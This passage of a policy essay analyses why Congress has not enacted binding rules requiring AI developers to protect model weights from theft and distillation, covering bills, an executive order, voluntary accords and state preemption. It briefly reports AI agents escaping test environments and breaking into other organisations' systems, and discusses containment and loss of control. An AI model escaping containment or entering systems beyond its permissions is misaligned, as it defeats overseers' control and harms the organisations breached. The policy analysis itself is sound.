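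CISA would also have had to revise its standards often, because attackers now use AI too. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described cyber operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups used Claude.

Section 6601 at least names foreign states as the attackers, and the NSA's guidance could describe SL5 in full. But the guidance is voluntary, and a customer or investor could not easily tell whether a company had followed it.

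Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's plan would have to incorporate widely accepted practices, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. RAND describes security level 2 (SL2) as mainly industry best practice, applied thoroughly, so a plan that followed only those practices might not exceed SL2 unless the Commerce Department's minimum requirements were stricter.

The annual audit would still be useful, because companies can fail to notice when their own controls are off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse did not block anything for the about 50,000 outside workers who rated its models' answers. The setting responsible also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. This was a failure to prevent misuse, not theft, and a later review found no evidence of worrying misuse. An auditor who checked that every promised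 control was working might have found the problem sooner, though an annual visit could have come months too late.

A better check is to hire skilled people to try to steal the weights. Anthropic proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that the law require regular tests of this kind, covering insiders as well as hackers, and that developers report the types of weakness found and their progress in fixing them. It also proposed that security be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Congress could make that standard much more specific by assigning a RAND security level to each degree of weapons capability and having the testers imitate the attacker that level is meant to stop.

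### Copying a model through its answers

Even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI trace the Chinese distillation campaigns to at least late 2024 and think China's government probably knew about them. The companies behind the campaigns spread their requests across many services so no single provider could easily see the whole operation. The agencies' advisory recommends countermeasures, but it came out nearly two years after the campaigns began, and developers do not have to follow it.

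Anthropic has tested a partial defence that gives users a shortened or paraphrased version of the model's reasoning. Its researchers trained other models on real transcripts to see how much they improved. ai.rud.is reports that the defence clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called its defences "not yet highly robust" against people who deliberately try to get around them.

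The biology result is a problem for a law concerned with weapons. But a rival can learn only from the answers it receives, so a developer whose model reliably refuses to discuss weapons also makes the model's knowledge of them harder to copy.

Anthropic's proposed framework would let developers report distillation campaigns to the government and to each other, which might reveal an operation spread across several companies. It would help most with detection, because closing an account doesn't take back the answers a company has already given.

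### Should the government protect the models itself?

The best argument for government involvement is that companies can't do some of the security work themselves. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of background checks and monitoring for staff, which they consider the closest a private company can come to security clearances, but they are unsure whether that is enough without government help. Intelligence agencies can also warn a company that a foreign service is interested in a particular employee, or describe an attack that isn't public.

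Several researchers who wrote RAND's study have since called for a national effort to reach SL5, in an essay for the think tank IFP. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has made a more modest request, for stronger partnerships with the government and better information sharing, as companies naturally prefer help to supervision.

Such strong security would place a heavy burden on AI developers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting research methods from the most capable states could require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit weight access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The SL5 draft might also make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. If these measures slowed American research enough, foreign rivals could catch up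 without stealing a model.

Government agencies have also lost some of their most closely guarded secrets. RAND's researchers list American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security, and cite the leaks of NSA and CIA secrets that had come to light by 2017. Putting several companies' models in one government facility would give spies a single, very valuable target.

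Officials would have more control over models kept in a government building than the Commerce Department had over Anthropic's models in June 2026. Anthropic's framework proposes that an agency should have to go to court before it restricts a model, and only for violations listed in the law. Officials' power over models at a government site would need limits at least as strict.

On balance, the case for government help is much stronger than the case for government custody. Agencies can give the kinds of help that President Trump's June 2026 memorandum proposes while the models stay with their developers. A closed government site makes most sense for a model so dangerous that nobody intends to sell access to it, because the developer would then lose no customers by isolating it. Such a site would take years to build, so Congress would have to plan it before anyone had trained the model.

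## Why has no binding requirement been enacted?

Neither chamber of Congress appears to have voted on a requirement to protect AI models from theft. The bills stalled before that point, for reasons that changed over time. S. 5616 was introduced too late in 2024 to advance, and the House export control bill never got a floor vote. In 2026, senators disagreed about who should test models, members of both parties disagreed about state laws, and the White House preferred voluntary agreements. These facts are on record, but how much each one mattered is mostly inference.

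### Where the bills stand

| Proposal | Latest known step |
|---|---|
| **S. 5616 (Romney group)** | Died in committee on 3 January 2025 |
| **ENFORCE Act** | Cleared its committee by 43 votes to 3, then died the same day as S. 5616 |
| **Hawley-Blumenthal bill** | Still in the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2026 |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Sent to House committees on 23 July 2026 |
| **American AI Security Act** | Introduced on 18 September 2026 |
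| **Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune draft** | Talks at a standstill in late September 2026, with no bill introduced |
| **Jacobs-Maloy-Beyer outline** | Published on 19 November 2026, not yet a bill |

The FRONTIER Act has bipartisan backing, with three sponsors from each party. The House referred it to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee, and it could stall in either. Any of these bills not enacted by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

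### Did the bills run out of time?

Most bills fail, so the failure of any one of them needs little explanation. In the Congress that received S. 5616, Senate bill numbers went past 5,600 and House bill numbers past 10,500. Only 274 measures became law, fewer than 2% of the total. That percentage slightly understates how many proposals succeed, because Congress often passes the text of one bill inside another. For example, H.R. 3919, the NSA playbook bill, counts as a failure, although a reduced version of it is now law.

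S. 5616 had almost no chance of passing because the Romney group introduced it only 15 days before the Congress ended, with the holidays in between. The committee would have had to act on it immediately.

Romney's retirement is at most a partial explanation, because Reed, Moran, King and Hassan all stayed in the Senate and none of them appears to have reintroduced the bill in the next two years. Their reasons are unclear, but one is likely that Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, which left Moran as the only one of the four in the majority. The bill would also have created a new regulatory office in the Commerce Department just as a new president was removing AI rules.

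Lack of time is a poor explanation for the failure of the ENFORCE Act, the House bill on export controls. Its committee approved it almost unanimously with more than seven months left in that Congress, but House leaders never brought it to a floor vote.

The calendar was tight again in 2026, partly because congressional leaders gave priority to other AI problems. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had scheduled a markup, where a committee amends and votes on a bill, before the August recess. He cancelled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

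### The Senate talks of September 2026

The best documented failure is the attempt by Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, to write a bill together. Cruz said publicly that they were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Thune's involvement made this a much more promising start than the Romney group ever had.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. The bill was still the AI safety bill most likely to advance that year.

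The senators published no text, but people close to the talks described the main terms to reporters. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could block the release of some models, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court.

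Stan says the main dispute is over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The reported terms don't mention theft of model weights. A duty to take reasonable steps could include protecting the weights, but that would depend on wording nobody outside the talks has seen.

By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that without agreement between the parties, any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Agreement mattered because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote indefinitely, and Republicans held fewer than 60 seats.

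Rival plans made agreement harder. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. In October the top Democrat on Cruz's committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks, the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats may also have held out because they expected to do better by waiting, but this is a guess, since no negotiator has given that reason. They won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats in November, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and will control both chambers from January.

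### The White House and mandatory rules

After President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, his administration consistently resisted proposals that might slow AI development, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Its position softened in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. Some officials publicly compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", but Tech Policy Press found that their May draft order ruled out mandatory licensing.

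Trump balked even at that draft. On 21 May he cancelled the signing, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as PBS reported. On 2 June he signed a revised version as Executive Order 14409. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary programme that works as follows:

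1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director uses the tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask whether its model is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

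The order covers models based only on their hacking ability. It would not cover a model that could guide a beginner through making a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers. The order calls for protection against hackers and disloyal insiders when a developer gives the government access to a model, but it sets no such conditions for the developer's own servers.

Section 3(c) of the order adds that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, "preclearance" or permits for new models. This limits what agencies can do under the order but does not restrict Congress. It also leaves room for a security requirement, which need not make developers get permission to release a model.

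Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for two of Anthropic's models. Bullock calls this a "de facto licensing regime". The administration was evidently willing to control AI models when it saw a danger. It may have been less willing to accept a statute, which would have bound officials as well as companies. The FRONTIER Act, for example, limits emergency orders.

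A president's opposition can stop a bill because members of his own party seldom want to help override a veto. But it is hard to show that White House opposition stopped any of these bills. The closest documented case is the abandoned plan to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, which the White House reportedly resisted. Trump's policy cannot explain why the two 2024 bills failed, because both died while Biden was president.

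### Did voluntary deals replace legislation?

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a "morally binding" agreement that no court will enforce. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) reports four layers of controls and audits, and says the signatories left open the possibility of putting them into law later.

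Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This slightly understates the outside audits, which go further than a company checking itself, but an audit of internal controls does not necessarily test whether a spy could steal a model.

On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

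The dates do not suggest that the accord stopped the Senate bill, since Everett and Gold reported the standstill before dawn on the day of the signing. The senators might have known that an agreement was coming, but they had been arguing about testing for weeks. The June order did not discourage legislation either. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act draft within two days of it, and Gottheimer argued that a law was needed because the order was voluntary.

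Voluntary deals may delay the next bill more than they hindered earlier ones. Members who want to see whether the accord works can reasonably ask to wait for the January standards, which are due four weeks after the current bills lapse. The June programme poses a different problem because the administration has not published the framework it uses to review models. In September a group of organisations asked for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that members of Congress needed it to write "guardrails on frontier AI" into law. Without the framework, legislators can't easily copy what works or see what is missing.

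Voluntary promises can also have unintended consequences for companies. WilmerHale advises clients to think carefully before making them and to check that they match what the company tells Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A broken promise could therefore give the new majorities a reason to investigate and legislate.

### State laws and the price of a federal one

The longest-running dispute is over preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. Many Republicans and technology companies want a single national rule, while many Democrats and safety groups oppose overriding state laws unless Congress replaces them with strong federal ones.

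In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The vote shows little about whether senators would accept preemption in return for federal safety rules, because the moratorium came with hardly any. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but negotiators left preemption out of the defense bill.

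The Trump administration has also tried to limit state laws without Congress. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If EPIC is right, companies that want to be free of state rules need Congress to pass a statute, which gives supporters of a security duty something to bargain with.

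Obernolte and Trahan tried to strike that bargain. Their June 2026 draft would have imposed federal duties on developers and, in exchange, blocked for three years any state law that specifically regulated the development of AI models. Kelley noted in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) that the draft would also have given existing federal programmes a legal basis. One safety group immediately objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour had all opposed it within ten days.

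### Bullock's case for fixing the draft

Bullock, who works on AI safety law, thinks the draft is the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI but would do more harm than good as written. His reasoning helps explain why people who wanted a binding federal law opposed this one.

Bullock begins with California, New York and Illinois, which have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, including theft of model weights. Some American developers already have binding duties related to security, then, but under state law rather than federal law. The state laws are fairly weak. Bullock says that xAI, Elon Musk's company, complies with California's by publishing a bare-bones plan in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for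 them, so companies that pay their own auditors may look for lenient ones.

He thinks a federal agency could do better because it has far more staff and experience in writing technical rules. He also wants the government to start building that expertise now, because if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, officials won't be able to learn how to regulate it in a few months.

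Bullock objects to the wording on preemption. He expects courts to decide whether a state law is "specifically regulating" development by looking at what it does in practice, regardless of how its drafters describe it. The wording could therefore affect more than the three state safety laws some commentators had in mind. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs treated inhumanely because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from regulating.

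On that approach, the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against building AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly state rules on chatbots for children. Bullock thinks it makes no political sense to give up popular child safety laws for a bill with no child safety provisions. He worries even more about future state laws. The draft would have stopped states from responding to new dangers until 2029, and Congress might not improve on its own rules before then. In particular, states could not have set a real standard for protecting models against theft.

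His solution is to override only the state laws that the federal law would replace. He predicts that most of the AI safety community, and several other groups, would then support the bill or at least stop opposing it. This is an informed guess, but the reaction to the FRONTIER Act in July gives it some support. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented that act as part of the same broader framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, judged the act an improvement, but not enough of one to win its support, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

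Even a perfect compromise on preemption might have failed because, as Bullock points out, neither Obernolte nor Trahan seemed to have the backing of party leaders. Preemption also had little to do with S. 5616's failure. California's law took effect only in 2026, so a federal bill had no such state law to override in December 2024.

### What did the companies want?

Lobbying may have played a part, but federal lobbying reports can't show who stopped a bill. Companies clearly had access, since one of the sources for the terms of the Senate talks was a lobbyist who took part in them. But companies must disclose only how much they spend and which bills they discuss, not which side they take or what they ask for, so companies on opposite sides of a security duty could file identical reports.

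Public statements show that the industry is divided. SIIA, the software trade association, told the House committee in 2024 that licences do not suit AI, and industry groups were among the opponents of the Great American AI Act. Anthropic, by contrast, has supported compulsory security tests and a statutory process for blocking unsafe models. Large developers have a commercial reason to support a legal minimum for security, because they already spend heavily on it and would pay less to comply than a rival that had neglected it.

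Most of the recorded objections concern licences, delays and government vetoes. Hardly anyone has argued in public that a company should be free to leave a dangerous model poorly protected. Some may still privately oppose a duty to protect weights, especially companies that expect compliance to be expensive.

Influence can also take forms that lobbying reports don't cover. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to investigate AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom project. That prediction is not evidence that the donations changed any policy.

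### Did the hacking incidents change the subject?

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. These incidents, and Mythos before them, gave Congress recent examples of AI doing damage, but there was no known equivalent for biological weapons.

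Concern about hacking has already affected policy, through the June order and Commerce's action against Anthropic. Hawley, Blumenthal and Subramanyam all cited break-ins by AI agents when they pressed for action on their bills.

CBRN weapons remained a concern for members of Congress in the Senate talks, Gottheimer's September bill and the FRONTIER Act, even as hacking and loss of control became more urgent.

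On balance, the incidents probably helped the binding bills. Trahan wrote that Mythos persuaded her to support the June draft, according to Bullock, and Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Without Mythos, the House might have had no bipartisan bill. But the incidents also gave sponsors more to negotiate. Containment, which is meant to stop a model from getting out on its own, shares some controls with security against theft, such as limits on data leaving a network, but a bill that covers both needs more rules and may attract more objections.

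The change may matter more for which capability triggers the requirement. Testers can find out fairly quickly whether a model can break into a practice network, but a good laboratory trial with novices takes months. Legislators who want a capability test may therefore settle for one that covers only hacking, as Trump's order did.

There is some evidence that support is growing. On 19 November, 26 members of the House founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which organises briefings and promotes legislation but has no formal power over bills. Its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, finds it notable that seven of the founders are Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI.

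The founders' announcement mentions catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security. A one-page summary from the caucus focuses on hacking and warns that AI has "drastically reduced the technical skills required for offensive cyber operations". Witnesses made the same uplift argument about biological weapons in 2023.

Twenty-six members are about 6% of the House, and joining a caucus is easy for a politician. Whitesides also promised "targeted" solutions that would not endanger innovation, but that could describe almost any policy. The founders cited polling in which more than half of voters called AI a major issue, but those voters may have been thinking of other AI issues. Candidates in the midterms campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale. A Congress that cares more about AI could easily spend its time on those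 subjects, as Cruz's committee did in the summer.

### Why section 6601 passed

Section 6601, which covers NSA guidance against AI theft, became law about six months after LaHood introduced H.R. 3919. It imposes no duties on companies, and none of the binding bills passed. The obvious explanation is that Congress will pass a law on AI theft only if it imposes no requirements on companies.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Companies had little reason to oppose a provision that let them ignore the NSA's advice, and negotiators had already removed the study of a government site.

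But H.R. 3919 and the Kelly-Young bill in the Senate also imposed no duties on companies, and neither became law on its own. The playbook advanced because the intelligence committees could put it in their yearly bill, which then became part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). A small provision can pass this way without a separate debate or vote. Kraus observes that most successful federal AI lawmaking since late 2022 has taken place in the annual defense bill. The fiscal 2026 version ran to 1,259 pages, and he notes that AI provisions in a bill of that size may get less attention.

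Adding a measure to the NDAA does not guarantee that it will pass, since negotiators dropped other AI measures from the same bill. But the NDAA can carry binding rules for private business. The law that contains section 6601 also contains the COINS Act, which restricts American investment in AI and other sensitive technologies linked to China and other countries of concern. Kraus says the Act gives the Treasury Department clear authority over existing rules that prohibit some investments and require investors to report others. Some of those rules apply to AI systems trained above a set amount of computing power. Congress authorised $150 million a year for two years to run the programme. Each year's amount is three times the single sum that S. 5616 would have authorised for its review office.

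So Congress was willing to impose binding AI rules on private companies, and to use a computing threshold, in the same law that left developers free to ignore the NSA. The COINS Act had advantages over a security duty because it restricts dealings with foreign rivals, leaves domestic research alone, and builds on rules the Treasury had already written. A sponsor of a security duty might follow its example by presenting theft as a way for China to obtain American technology, as LaHood's group did.

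Committee jurisdiction may also matter. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, so they could give it a new task in a bill they already controlled. S. 5616, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act all went to committees that deal with commerce. The defense bill's managers would normally want the agreement of those committees' leaders, who have their own plans for AI, before adding a duty on private developers.

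Section 6601 is a single success, so it can't show which of these differences was decisive. It imposed no duties on companies, had powerful sponsors and a friendly committee, was part of a bill that Congress felt bound to pass, and involved no fight over state laws. A fairer test would be to attach a short security duty to the NDAA and see who objected.

The main binding proposals have all combined a duty to protect model weights with other measures. The Romney group added a government veto over releases, while Obernolte and Trahan added audits, emergency orders and preemption. A member might oppose either package without objecting to the duty itself.
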